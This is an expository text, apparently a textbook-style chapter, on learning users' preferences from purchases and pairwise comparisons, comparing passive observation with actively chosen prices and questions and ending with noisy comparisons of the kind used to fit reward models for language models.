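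With the all-pairs procedure, a designer can at least notice the danger in advance. When coffee goes on offer, its price relative to bread falls to 1, which is inside the interval from 0 to 2 that past purchases left open, so the learner can report that those purchases don't determine what the user will do. The support vector machine returns one weight vector and one prediction, with no indication that the prediction is uncertain, so a careful designer would keep the intervals as well.

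Even when prices vary a lot, the learner can misjudge the user's preferences if prices move together with what the user wants. For example, a shop that expects a rush for fruit before a holiday may raise the price just when the user is planning a fruit salad. The user buys the fruit anyway, and the learner concludes that the user values fruit highly all year. Aguiar and Kashaev avoid this problem by using an experiment in which the researchers set the prices.

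## Choosing prices and budgets to find out what a buyer values

A learner that sets the prices can raise the price of coffee until the user switches to bread, instead of waiting for an informative shopping trip. The price at which they switch shows how much more they value coffee. The learner also knows that nothing the user wanted that day caused the price to rise. Balcan and colleagues used this idea to develop procedures that recover the utility function exactly. In their model, the learner sets the user's budget as well as the prices, and the user always buys the best basket they can afford, choosing the cheapest if several are equally good.

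### Binary search on a price ratio

For a linear user, the learner first sets every price to 1 and gives the user enough money to buy everything. The user leaves out only goods with a weight of zero, which the learner can then ignore.

Next the learner picks a reference good, say bread, and compares the other goods with it one at a time. To compare coffee with bread, it fixes the price of bread at 1, makes everything else prohibitively expensive, and sets the budget to the lower of the two prices. The user then spends all the money on whichever gives more value per unit of money. As with observed purchases, the price ratio becomes a lower bound on the ratio of the weights if they buy coffee and an upper bound if they buy bread. The learner always sets the price ratio to the middle of the remaining range, so each purchase halves the range.

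Suppose the user values coffee, bread and fruit at 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18, and the learner knows that coffee is worth at most four times as much as bread. The learner first prices coffee at 2, and the user buys bread. The user then buys coffee at 1 and at 1.5, but bread when coffee is priced at 1.75. After three more purchases, the learner knows that the ratio is between 1.72 and 1.75, which is consistent with the true ratio of 1.73.

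Halving alone never reaches an exact answer, so Balcan and colleagues assume that the weights are fractions with at most b bits in the numerator and in the denominator. Two different fractions of this kind can't be arbitrarily close, so the range eventually contains only one. The number of halvings is proportional to b, and the whole procedure takes on the order of bd queries.

If the learner knows that the weights are whole hundredths, there are about 3,000 possible ratios between two of them, and 12 well-chosen prices are enough to identify the right one. For our user, the ratio is 26 to 15. The weights sum to one, so they must be either (0.26, 0.15, 0.59) or (0.52, 0.30, 0.18), and one more purchase, with coffee and fruit at the same price, shows which. With ten goods there are nine ratios to find, which takes at most 109 purchases including the first one. The passive bound for ten goods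 was about 660 purchases, and the passive learner still mispredicts one purchase in twenty.

The procedure isn't meant to be realistic. A real shop would remove the other goods from sale, but Balcan and colleagues keep them out of the basket by pricing them at 2 to the power 10b, where b is the number of bits per weight. With seven bits, that is about 10²¹ times the price of bread.

The same search works when the value of a good drops in steps. Suppose the user values the first half of a loaf more than the second. The learner finds the value of the first half by binary search, using budgets too small to buy all of that half. It then sets prices at which the user wants the first half-loaf most, coffee next and the second half-loaf last, and searches for the budget at which the user first buys coffee. At that budget the user has bought all of the first half-loaf, so the learner knows where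 the value drops, which a passive learner had to know in advance.

### Why one or two baskets can be enough

Take a user with CES utility and ρ below 1, so that the goods are imperfect substitutes. If a little more money spent on coffee would add more utility than the same money spent on bread, the user would move money from bread to coffee. So when the basket contains some of both and the user could still buy more of either, the extra utility per unit of money must be equal for the two goods. Economists call this the first-order condition. For goods i and j of a CES user it becomes

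wᵢ/wⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ) × (xᵢ/xⱼ)^(1−ρ)

Suppose ρ = 1/2, coffee and bread both cost 1, and the user buys four times as much coffee as bread. Then the weight on coffee is 4^(1/2) = 2 times the weight on bread. A learner that knows ρ needs only one purchase to find the weights, however many goods there are, because every good with a positive weight appears in the basket.

If the learner doesn't know ρ, it needs a second purchase at different prices. Suppose it gives the user 0.5 to spend, and at equal prices they buy 0.4 of a unit of coffee and 0.1 of bread. It then doubles the price of coffee, and the user buys 0.17 of each. Doubling the relative price of coffee divided the ratio of coffee to bread by four, so 4^(1−ρ) = 2 and ρ = 1/2. The learner keeps the budget small so that the user can't reach the limit of one unit of any good.

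A Leontief user, who wants goods in fixed proportions, has the utility function

u(x) = min(x₁/w₁, …, x_d/w_d)

In this function, a weight is the amount of a good needed for one unit of utility. If every price is 1 and the budget is 0.5, someone who wants two slices of bread with every slice of cheese buys 1/3 of a slice of bread and 1/6 of a slice of cheese. Doubling these amounts gives the weights, 2/3 and 1/3.

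These results depend on measuring the amounts precisely. If ρ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, a user with weights of 2 to 1 buys 1,024 times as much coffee as bread at equal prices, and a shop that rounds to the nearest gram may record no bread. The results also assume the user has a CES function. With three or more goods, the learner can partly check this assumption, because the two purchases give a separate estimate of ρ for each good other than the reference good, and these estimates should agree.

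The table compares the two ways of learning, omitting logarithmic factors. The passive learner mispredicts at most a fraction ε of purchases, while the learner that sets prices finds the utility function exactly.

| Utility function | Watching purchases | Setting prices and budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | order of d/ε | order of bd |
| k straight pieces per good | order of kd/ε, if the learner knows the lengths | order of bkd, lengths unknown |
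| CES | order of d/ε, if the learner knows ρ | 2 |
| Leontief | 1 | 1 |

The passive bound for CES users grows with d/ε, even though one basket can reveal all the weights. Balcan and colleagues don't discuss this gap, but the limit of one unit per good probably explains part of it. Take the user with weights of 2 to 1 and ρ = 1/2 again, with both prices at 1 and a budget of 1.5. Without the limit they would buy 1.2 units of coffee and 0.3 of bread, but with it they buy one unit of coffee and half a unit of bread. The first-order condition now gives only an inequality, that coffee's weight is at least 1.41 times bread's. With a budget of 2 the user buys everything and the learner finds out nothing about the ratio. A passive guarantee has to cover shops where most purchases hit this limit. The proof also uses a general theorem whose bound depends on the number of unknown weights and not on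 how much each basket reveals. The d/ε result is only an upper bound, so a passive learner may need far fewer purchases.

### A buyer who wants only a few items

Zhang and Conitzer study a buyer who can keep unspent money, unlike the users above, who have no other use for their budget. The buyer wants at most k items and takes those with the largest surplus of value over price, leaving any item priced above its value to them. Because the buyer weighs each item against money, the learner can find the items' actual values, not only their ratios.

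Suppose the values are whole numbers from 0 to W. If the buyer is willing to buy all the items for sale, their decision about one item doesn't affect the others, and the learner can run a binary search on every item's value at once. The search is harder when the buyer wants only one of a hundred items. If the learner prices every item in the middle of its possible range, the buyer takes the best bargain, and the learner finds out little about the other 99.

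Zhang and Conitzer's learner first finds the value of one reference item, with the others priced out of reach, and from then on offers that item at half a unit below its value. It prices every other item near the top of its range. If the buyer takes the reference item, none of the items they left can be worth much more than its price, so the learner trims a little off the top of many ranges. If the buyer passes over the reference item, they must have found k better bargains, and for each of those the learner keeps only the thin slice at the top. It sets the prices so that it gains about the same amount of information either way. When d is much larger than k, the number of queries is close to

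(d log W) / (k log(d/k)) + d/k

No method can do much better. Each answer from the buyer is a set of at most k items, which carries about k log(d/k) bits, and the learner needs d log W bits to know all the values. The second term comes from cases where one item is worth 0 and all the others are worth 1. To find the worthless item, the learner may have to test nearly every item, k at a time.

For 100 items with values up to 1,000 and a buyer who wants one, the formula gives about 250 queries. Searching for each value separately would take 1,000. For a buyer who wants ten items, the formula gives about 40 queries, compared with 100 for separate searches in groups of ten.

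Zhang and Conitzer also analyse a passive learner, which watches the same buyer at prices it doesn't control. For 100 items, k = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, with constants set to one, their lower bound is about 2,100 purchases and their upper bound about 15,000. At k = 10 the upper bound rises to about 98,000, because the learner has to predict a bigger basket and one wrong item makes the whole prediction wrong. The active learner needs fewer queries at k = 10, because it learns more from each basket.

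In their simulations, passive observation worked much better than these bounds suggest. They drew values and prices uniformly at random, keeping prices at or below zero so that the buyer always took exactly k items. After 500 purchases, the learner mispredicted fewer than 10% of new ones in every case they tried, with up to 100 items or with k up to 25, and the error hardly depended on the number of items or on k. When prices vary independently, a passive learner sees many of the informative situations an active learner would create.

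### Putting a price on waiting

Someone's choice between 80 today and 100 next month depends on how much a month's delay matters to them, and a learner can vary the amounts as a shop varies prices. In *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, Chase and Prasad (2018) study users who choose between two plans, each listing payments over m periods. Under exponential discounting, the user multiplies a payment t periods away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

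If a passive learner assumes only that later payments count for less, the number of choices it needs grows in proportion to the number of periods, m, because each period has its own weight. If it assumes exponential discounting, the number grows only with the logarithm of m. The difference in value between two plans is then a polynomial in the discount factor γ of degree at most m − 1, so the user's choice between them changes at most m − 1 times as γ goes from 0 to 1. With n pairs of plans, there are at most n(m − 1) + 1 patterns of answers. The VC dimension, which determines how many observations a passive learner needs, is the largest n for which all 2ⁿ patterns can occur. For 365 daily payments, it is at most 12 with exponential discounting, compared with at least 364 if the learner assumes only that later payments count for less.

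A learner that chooses which plans to offer needs only two periods to estimate the discount factor γ. It offers the user 50 today or 100 next month, then adjusts the first amount by binary search until the user is indifferent between the two. If the user is indifferent at 80 today, γ is 0.8. Seven questions determine γ to within 0.01, however long the plans run.

This is very efficient, but it relies heavily on the assumed form of discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, which Chase and Prasad also cover, the user divides a payment t periods away by 1 + αt. A hyperbolic user with α = 0.25 is also indifferent between 80 today and 100 next month. But they would choose 100 in thirteen months over 90 in twelve, because at that distance an extra month reduces a payment's value by only 6%. A learner that assumed exponential discounting would predict that they take the 90, and more questions about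 this month and next would never reveal the mistake.

### Finding profitable prices without the utility function

Sellers usually care about profit rather than predicting choices, recovering weights or making good proposals. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014) considers a merchant who sets prices up to a maximum of 1 but can't change the user's budget, as when customers shop with gift certificates. The user has linear utility and always spends the whole budget, so the merchant makes more profit by steering them towards goods that are cheap to produce. The merchant starts with every price at the maximum and lowers the prices of unsold goods until the user switches.

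Some weights remain unknown, but the merchant doesn't need them. Suppose our user has 2 to spend. They would buy bread before coffee only if bread cost less than 0.58, and fruit before coffee only if fruit cost less than 0.35. Even after buying both, they would have more than 1 left for coffee, so they buy a whole unit of it at any prices the merchant can set. The merchant should therefore charge the maximum for coffee, whatever its exact weight.

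In *Watch and Learn*, Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015) go further and look for profitable prices without first estimating a utility function. Their buyer picks the basket x that maximises v(x) − p·x, the value of the basket minus its price. Suppose there is one good, v(x) = √x, and each unit costs the seller 1 to make. At price p the buyer takes 1/(4p²) units, so the profit is 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²). This isn't concave in p, so standard methods for maximising concave functions don't apply. But as a function of the quantity sold, the profit is √x/2 − x, which is concave. Its maximum is at x = 1/16, which the buyer chooses when the price is 2.

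The trick works for many goods if v is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the basket by s multiplies its value by s^r for some fixed r. The highest prices at which the buyer will choose basket x are the slopes of v at x, and by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, the revenue at those prices is r·v(x). Profit is r·v(x) minus the production cost, so it is concave in x if v is concave and the cost is convex.

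The seller can't choose quantities directly, so it needs two nested searches. The inner search fixes a target basket and looks for prices at which the buyer will choose it. The seller starts with all prices at zero, raises the price of any good the buyer takes too much of, lowers the price of any good the buyer takes too little of, and then averages the prices it has tried. In the example, with a target of 1/16, the buyer takes 1/4 at a price of 1, so the seller raises the price, and 1/36 at a price of 3, so the seller lowers it. The outer search compares the profits from different targets and moves towards the more profitable ones. Roth and colleagues show that a city could set road tolls in the same way to reduce total travel time, without knowing how congestion slows each road.

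The method requires v to be strongly concave, so that purchases change gradually with prices, and this excludes linear utility. It is also slow, because the optimisation algorithm in the outer search tries on the order of d^4.5 targets (more than 30,000 for ten goods), and each target needs its own series of price changes. Theorists count this as efficient because the number of targets is polynomial in d, but no shop could make that many price changes with one customer.

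The seller ends up with good prices and the slopes of v at the baskets it tried, but knows little else about v. That is enough as long as nothing changes. If the cost of production doubled, the seller would have to search again, whereas a seller who knew v could calculate the new prices.

The learner's goal also determines who benefits from what it learns. At the profitable price of 2, the seller earns 1/16 and the buyer gains 1/8. At a price of 1, the seller earns nothing and the buyer gains 1/4, which is more than their combined gain of 3/16 at the higher price. A learner working for the buyer would choose a price of 1, and could find it by watching the same purchases. *Social Welfare and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Ji, Mehta and Telgarsky, 2018) studies how to maximise profit and how to maximise social welfare, and gives a simple gradient method for the latter that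 improves on the earlier methods of Roth and colleagues.

### What it costs to experiment with prices

While a seller is learning, its prices may be far from the best ones. Amin and colleagues bound the resulting loss for their linear user. If there are ten goods and the values are multiples of 0.01, the learning phase takes about 133 purchases, with constants set to one. Each of these purchases can cost the seller at most ten times the maximum price of a good, so the total loss is at most about 1,330 times that price. The average loss per purchase shrinks as the customer keeps buying, but it is guaranteed to be no more than 0.1 times the maximum price only after about 13,300 purchases. At one shopping trip a week, the learning phase alone would last two and a half years, and the customer's tastes may change in that time.

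Customers may also notice that the seller is learning from their purchases and choose differently to mislead the seller. In the binary search for the value of coffee, the user faces a coffee price of 1.5, a bread price of 1 and a budget of 1. An honest user buys two thirds of a unit of coffee, worth 0.35 to them. If they buy bread instead, they get 0.30, a loss of 0.05, but the learner concludes that coffee is worth at most 1.5 times as much as bread and never tests a higher ratio again. If the seller later uses this estimate to set the price of coffee, the user may recover the loss on the next trip and gain on every later one.

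Amin and colleagues report that Cummings, Echenique and Wierman found that a seller can't learn anything from such strategic buyers unless it can assume that the utility function is a sum of separate functions, one for each good. A linear function meets this condition, but plain binary search still doesn't protect the seller against the user who buys the bread. Zhang and Conitzer point out that honest answers become an equilibrium if the learner commits to Vickrey–Clarke–Groves pricing, an auction rule under which buyers' answers affect what they receive but not what they pay for it. A seller that accepts this rule can no longer use the answers to charge each buyer the most profitable price.

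## Comparing pairs of options: pairs given and pairs chosen

A learner that can't set prices can still show the user two options and ask which one they prefer. Comparisons also make it easier to see the effect of choosing the questions, because passive and active learners get the same kind of answer. If the user never makes a mistake, any difference between the two learners comes from the pairs the user sees.

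### What one answer rules out

A user with linear utility picks option a over option b when w·a > w·b, or equivalently when w·(a − b) > 0. Only the difference between the options matters, so adding a loaf to both changes nothing. The weight vectors that would leave the user indifferent, those with w·(a − b) = 0, form a plane through the origin. The user's answer shows which side of the plane the true weights are on. For three goods, this plane cuts the triangle of possible weights along a straight line. A comparison makes only one such cut, while a purchase can make several at once because the user turns down every other basket they could have afforded.

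We can also read the same condition by treating the difference a − b as a point and the weights as defining a plane. The answer then shows which side of the plane the point is on. The region on one side of a plane is called a half-space. Learning a half-space from labelled points is one of the oldest problems in machine learning, and most of the theory of comparisons comes from it.

### Given pairs: good predictions, unknown weights

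Suppose the pairs come from a source the learner doesn't control, and the learner picks any weights that fit all the answers so far. Using the theory of half-spaces, Ge and colleagues show that it can predict the answers to new pairs from the same source after a number of comparisons of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For ten features and ε = δ = 0.05, with constants set to one, this is about 260 comparisons. The bound for purchases was about 660, only because its first term has an extra factor of ln(1/ε). The difference doesn't mean that a comparison is more informative than a purchase. The classic bound for half-spaces also contained this factor until Steve Hanneke tightened it much later, as Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) note in *Point Location and Active Learning*.

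The learner may be unable to work out the user's weights from the pairs it is given. Suppose a shop sells hampers of coffee, bread and fruit, and in every pair the larger hamper contains more of all three goods. No weight is negative and the weights sum to one, so the larger hamper always has the higher utility and the user always picks it. A user who cares only about coffee, with weights (1, 0, 0), gives the same answers as a user who cares only about bread, with weights (0, 1, 0). The learner gets the same data in both cases, so it must make the same guess or, if it guesses at random, draw from the same distribution.

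These two weight vectors are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so every guess is at least √2/2, or about 0.71, from one of them. For at least one of the two users, the learner's guess is therefore off by at least √2/2 with probability at least one half, however many comparisons it sees. This means no sample size is enough to recover the weights for any ε below √2/2 and δ below one half. The learner can still predict every answer in this shop correctly, even before it has seen any.

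Ge and colleagues' example is extreme, but ordinary data can hide some of the weights in the same way. If every pair trades coffee against bread and contains equal amounts of fruit, the learner can find the ratio of the first two weights but nothing about the third. (The proof needs error-free answers, since a user who slips more often on close calls would reveal something even about the hampers.)

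At the other extreme, suppose the differences between the options are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of new pairs the learner mispredicts is then the angle between the true and estimated weights, divided by 180 degrees. A learner that mispredicts 1% of pairs is off by 1.8 degrees, which puts its estimate within about 0.02 of the truth for the user with weights (0.52, 0.30, 0.18). Good predictions therefore imply good weights only if the pairs cut the version space close to the true weights from every side, and a passive learner can't ensure that.

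### Halving the version space

A learner that builds its own pairs can choose where each answer cuts the set of possible weights. Suppose it offers the user either one unit of coffee, (1, 0, 0), or a mixture with a fraction c of a unit of each good, (c, c, c). Since the weights sum to one, the mixture is always worth exactly c, so the user picks the coffee if its weight is greater than c. The learner can therefore find the weight of coffee by binary search and then do the same for bread.

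| Question | Options | User picks | What the learner then knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee, or 0.5 of each good | Coffee | Coffee's weight is between 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | Coffee, or 0.75 of each | Mixture | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | Coffee, or 0.625 of each | Mixture | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | Coffee, or 0.5625 of each | Mixture | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| 5 | Coffee, or 0.53125 of each | Mixture | 0.5 to 0.531 |
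| 6 | Bread, or 0.25 of each | Bread | Bread's weight is between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 7 | Bread, or 0.375 of each | Mixture | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 8 | Bread, or 0.3125 of each | Mixture | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 9 | Bread, or 0.28125 of each | Bread | 0.281 to 0.3125 |

Bread needs one fewer question because coffee's weight is at least 0.5, so bread's can be at most 0.5. If the learner uses the midpoint of each interval and assigns the remaining weight to fruit, its estimate is (0.516, 0.297, 0.188), which differs from the true weights by a total of 0.015.

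We can measure how much choosing c helps by asking the same kind of question with random values of c. A random c is useful only if it falls inside the current interval, which happens less often as the interval shrinks. Locating coffee's weight as precisely as the first five questions did would take about 63 random questions on average. More generally, Wang and Dughmi (2026) write in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that with one unknown threshold, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε answers, while binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε).

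Ge and colleagues' algorithm does this for any number of features. In the example, the weight of fruit is whatever the other two weights leave over, so its interval is twice as wide as theirs. With more features, these errors would add up. The algorithm avoids this by searching along d − 1 perpendicular axes that lie inside the set of possible weights, which for three goods means two axes on the triangle. It measures how far the version space extends along the first axis and finds the cut that crosses the axis at the middle of that range. It then builds a pair of options whose difference is perpendicular to the plane through that cut and the origin. Such a plane exists for any cut because the triangle doesn't pass through the origin. The algorithm uses the user's answer to decide which half to keep.

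The learner repeats this until the version space extends no more than 2ε/√(d−1) along the axis, and then moves on to the next axis. At the end, the true weights lie inside a box with sides of this length. The distance from the centre of the box to a corner is half the side times √(d−1), which is exactly ε, so the centre is a good enough estimate. The total number of questions is about

(d − 1) log₂(√(d−1) / (2ε))

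which is of the order of d log(√d/ε). For ten features and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 65 questions, or 72 if we round up to whole questions on each axis. Halving the allowed error adds nine questions, whereas a passive learner that wants to halve its share of wrong predictions needs about twice as many comparisons.

### Why about d log(1/ε) questions are necessary

A counting argument shows that choosing pairs more cleverly could not reduce the number of questions much further. Each question has two possible answers, so after q questions there are at most 2^q sequences of answers, and the learner can end with at most 2^q different estimates. This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

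An estimate is good enough only for users whose weights are within ε of it. For three goods, these users occupy a disc of radius ε around the estimate, so the discs around the possible estimates must cover the whole triangle. The triangle has an area of 0.866 and a disc of radius 0.01 has an area of 0.000314, so the learner needs at least 2,757 possible estimates. Eleven questions allow only 2,048, so the learner must be ready to ask at least 12. Ge and colleagues' formula also gives about 12 for three goods, or 14 with rounding.

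With d features, the disc becomes a ball in d − 1 dimensions, and its volume is proportional to ε^(d−1). The same argument gives

q ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε) + log₂(V/B)

where V is the volume of the set of possible weights and B is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The last term is negative when there are many features, but it doesn't depend on ε. For ten features and ε = 0.01, the bound is 42 questions, compared with 65 from the halving formula. Both numbers rise by nine each time ε halves, so as the allowed error shrinks, d log(1/ε) is the right order. A learner that was allowed to fail for half of all possible weights would save only one question.

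The argument uses only the fact that each question has two possible answers, so it also applies to a learner that sets the prices of two goods and sees which one the user buys.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

The halving algorithm assumes that the learner can build any pair of options. Often the learner has only a pool of existing options, such as the films in a catalogue or the replies a language model has already written. A pool-based learner chooses which pairs from this pool to ask about.

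When only one number is unknown, choosing pairs from a pool works nearly as well as choosing them freely. Suppose the pool contains 63 pairs of the kind in the table, each offering coffee or a mixture, with random values of c. The learner can sort the pairs by c and run a binary search. Six answers are enough to determine how the user would answer the other 57.

With three goods there are two unknown weights, and choosing which pairs to ask about may not save any questions. Suppose the triangle contains a circle of radius 0.02 centred on the user's true weights, and the pool has 100 pairs whose cuts all just touch the circle, spaced evenly around it. Every answer puts the weights on the circle's side of the cut. But a user whose weights lay just beyond the point where the 57th cut touches the circle would answer the 57th pair differently and the other 99 the same way. The learner can't rule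 this user out without asking about the 57th pair. The same is true of every other pair, so it has to ask all 100 questions.

This is a version of an example in Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, where the learner has to label points on a circle and a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. Allowing a few errors doesn't help much, because a learner that may mislabel k of the m points still has to ask on the order of m/k questions in a similar example. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows that the problem persists for planes through the origin in three dimensions, which is the form that comparisons of three goods take.

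A learner that can build its own pairs avoids this problem. It first ignores the pool and halves the triangle as before. After at most 14 questions, the version space fits inside the circle, and the learner knows the answers to all 100 pairs without having asked about any of them. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, for any pool of n pairs with d features, a learner that can also construct questions needs on the order of d log n questions, up to a factor of log² d. This is close to the minimum because d weights can produce on the order of n^d different patterns of answers.

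This result also gives a way to predict the user's answers for any source of pairs. The learner collects pairs from the source without showing them to the user, asks the user constructed questions to work out the answers for all of those pairs, and picks weights that fit the answers. It needs the collected pairs because even nearly accurate weights can give wrong predictions if the source produces only near-ties.

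Constructed questions don't help with every kind of preference. If a user likes coffee only when its strength falls within a narrow band, the learner can offer cups of any strength, but the user will refuse every cup outside the band, and a refusal doesn't show whether the band is higher or lower. Wang and Dughmi show that for intervals in general, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε questions even if it can construct them freely. Constructed questions help with linear utility because an answer about one pair constrains the answers to pairs that look quite different. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that logarithmic learning is possible for an infinite class of preferences only if a fixed number of questions can always halve the remaining possibilities, but this is still unproven and unrefuted.

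### When a pool is good enough

The 100 pairs around the circle are bad for a user at its centre but much less so for most others. Suppose the user's weights lie outside the circle, and 25 of the cuts, all next to each other, separate them from the circle. The learner asks about random pairs until it has seen both kinds of answer, which takes about four questions. It then runs two binary searches around the circle to find where the answers change, which takes about a dozen more. Dasgupta shows that if every possible pattern of answers is equally likely, the average number of questions for m points on a circle is of the order of log m.

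If the pool grew to a million pairs and a quarter of the cuts still separated the user from the circle, the learner would still need about four random questions, and only the binary searches would get longer. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn for this sort of reason that lower bounds of order 1/ε need careful interpretation. They show that in many problems where active learning was thought not to help, it does help in the limit, often exponentially. This is reassuring if the learner can ask many questions, but less so if it can ask only twenty and the user may be at the centre of the circle.

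Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study a learner whose pool of possible queries is all pairs of n known items. Each item is a point in d dimensions, and the user prefers items closer to some ideal point, a model that also covers linear utility. The learner adds the items to its ranking one at a time, in random order. It asks the user to compare two items only when earlier answers don't already determine the result.

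Earlier answers usually settle a new comparison. Once the learner has ranked k items, the region that contains the user's ideal point is usually so small that a comparison with a new item splits it with a probability on the order of d/k². There are k such comparisons, so the new item needs about d/k questions, and ranking all n items takes on the order of d log n. By the same kind of counting argument as before, ranking 100 items in three dimensions takes at least about 34 answers. Ordinary sorting, which ignores the geometry, takes about 660, and asking about every pair would take 4,950. In Jamieson and Nowak's simulations with 100 items, the learner never needed more than twice the minimum.

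Random pairs work badly for this task. To be sure of the full ranking, the learner must ask about every pair whose cut forms a side of the region around the user's ideal point, and in three dimensions there are at least three such pairs. A random selection must cover 79% of the pool, or about 3,900 comparisons, to have an even chance of including three particular pairs. This is consistent with the earlier result about given pairs, because predicting most of the answers takes far fewer comparisons than recovering the full ranking. With constants set to one, about 120 random comparisons would be enough to predict 95% of the answers in three dimensions.

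Here too, some users require many more questions than the average. If the items lie along a parabola, for example, some users' regions have n − 1 sides, and the learner has to ask about each side.

A general rule for any pool is to ask about the pair that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. Dasgupta proves that if all N possible patterns of answers are equally likely, this greedy rule needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many questions as the best strategy. For 100 pairs and three goods, there are at most 5,051 patterns, so the factor is at most about 34, which is too loose to be of much practical use for a pool that small. The rule can do worse than the best strategy because it is based only on the next question, and a less even split now sometimes makes much better questions available later.

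The learner can also ask fewer questions if it already knows something about the user. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user's weights point in one of D known directions. For example, a user might compare each of 1,000 loaves with the one they have at home and care about only one of ten features. The learner doesn't know which feature it is or how good the loaf at home is. A separate binary search for each feature would take about 100 questions. The paper's method chooses questions that advance all the searches together, so it needs only on the order of D + log n questions for n loaves, or about 20 here with constants set to one. Without any restriction on the weights, the learner could need all 1,000 questions in the worst case.

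### Options that nobody can judge

The fifth question in the table asks the user to choose between a unit of coffee and 0.53125 of a unit each of coffee, bread and fruit. Someone could answer it with effort. But if the options are candidates for a kidney and one feature is the number of dependents, the algorithm may ask about a patient with 0.53 dependents. Dasgupta warns that constructed questions can be so unnatural that they bewilder people, and Black and colleagues point out that an artificial example may have no sensible answer.

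Language models raise a further problem, because the features are numbers that a program computes from a text, and to ask a particular question the learner has to find a text with particular features. Ge and colleagues assume that it can do this to any precision. They acknowledge that this is hard in practice, but they cite experiments in which researchers generated useful artificial examples for text classification. Their proof also leaves some room for error. If each cut misses the middle by at most a tenth of the width of the version space, an answer still removes at least two fifths of the space, and the learner needs about 88 questions instead of 65.

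Whether constructed options make sense depends on the domain. Jamieson and Nowak describe an optician who shows a patient a series of lenses and asks whether each is better or worse than the last. The optician can produce any of millions of possible prescriptions, and the patient can judge each one by looking through the lenses, so a handful of questions is enough.

Even when the options are natural, halving makes later questions harder. By the fifth question, the user is comparing a coffee worth 0.52 to them with a mixture worth 0.531. A Bradley–Terry user with β = 10 would wrongly choose the coffee about 47% of the time.

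## Choosing questions when answers are noisy

When the user sometimes answers wrongly, the learner has to judge how well each weight vector explains all the answers together. It can do this whether it chose the pairs or was given them, but the user's mistakes greatly reduce the advantage of choosing them.

### Fitting weights to given pairs

Suppose the learner has n comparisons between pairs it didn't select. For any candidate weights w, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of w, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that maximizes it. The utility difference is w·z, where z = a − b is the difference between the two options' features, so fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the feature differences. Liu, Shi and Sun explain this for the comparisons that train language models in *Reinforcement Learning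 from Human Feedback* (2026).

Suppose the user with weights (0.52, 0.30, 0.18) and β = 10 is asked 100 times to choose between one unit of coffee and one unit each of bread and fruit, and picks the coffee 60 times. The likelihood is highest when the model's probability of choosing coffee is also 60%, which means 10 × (2w₁ − 1) = ln(60/40), so w₁ = 0.520. If the user had picked coffee 55 or 65 times, as could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been 0.510 or 0.531.

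Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of this estimate for any set of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate ŵ satisfies

√( (1/n) Σ ((ŵ − w)·zᵢ)² ) ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The left side is the typical error in the estimated utility differences, averaged over the pairs in the data. It falls with the square root of n, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound does not limit the error in directions in which the pairs never differ, such as the weight the user puts on fruit when every question offers coffee or bread.

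If the pairs differ by a fixed typical amount in every direction, the error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, and the learner needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the true weights. For ten features (d = 10) and ε = 0.01, that is 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

One of the dropped constants can be very large. The logistic curve is nearly flat when one option is much better than the other, so answers to such questions barely depend on the exact weights. Zhu and colleagues' bound allows for the flattest part of the curve possible. If β times the utility difference can reach 10, their bound on the error grows by a factor of about 22,000. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this factor to its square root, about 148. Both factors describe a worst case in which every question has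 one option that is much better.

A good fit can still lead to bad proposals. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which a learner that always proposes the option with the highest estimated utility loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. One mistaken answer can give an option that rarely appears in the data the highest estimate, so the learner proposes it. Their remedy, pessimism, is to score each option by the lowest utility that is still plausible given the data. The loss then shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, as long as the data cover the best option well, even if they cover the others badly.

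### What the user's mistakes reveal

When one of two hampers contains more of everything, a user who never makes mistakes always picks it, so we learn nothing about their weights from the choice. A Bradley–Terry user sometimes picks the smaller hamper, and how often depends on their weights. Suppose the larger hamper has an extra 0.2 units of coffee, 0.1 of bread and 0.1 of fruit. Our user picks it 82% of the time. Someone who cares only about coffee would pick it 88% of the time, and someone who cares only about bread, 73%.

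The learner can infer from the 82% frequency that the utility difference is about 0.152. Since the weights sum to one, the difference equals 0.1 + 0.1w₁, so coffee's weight is about 0.52. Maximum likelihood can therefore recover weights from pairs that would not reveal them if the user never erred. Ge and colleagues say that a highly structured noise model gives the learner more information from each query.

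That information can mislead the learner if its model is wrong. If the user's β is really 12 and the learner assumes 10, it sees the larger hamper win 86% of the time and concludes that coffee's weight is 0.82 instead of 0.52. The same mistake does little harm when the options are close. With coffee against bread and fruit, it only moves the estimate from 0.520 to 0.524, because near a tie the estimate depends mostly on which option wins more often and only a little on the margin. Learning from the hampers is also slow. Even with the right β, it takes about 680 answers to bring the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) down to 0.1.

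### Predicting the better option in a near-tie

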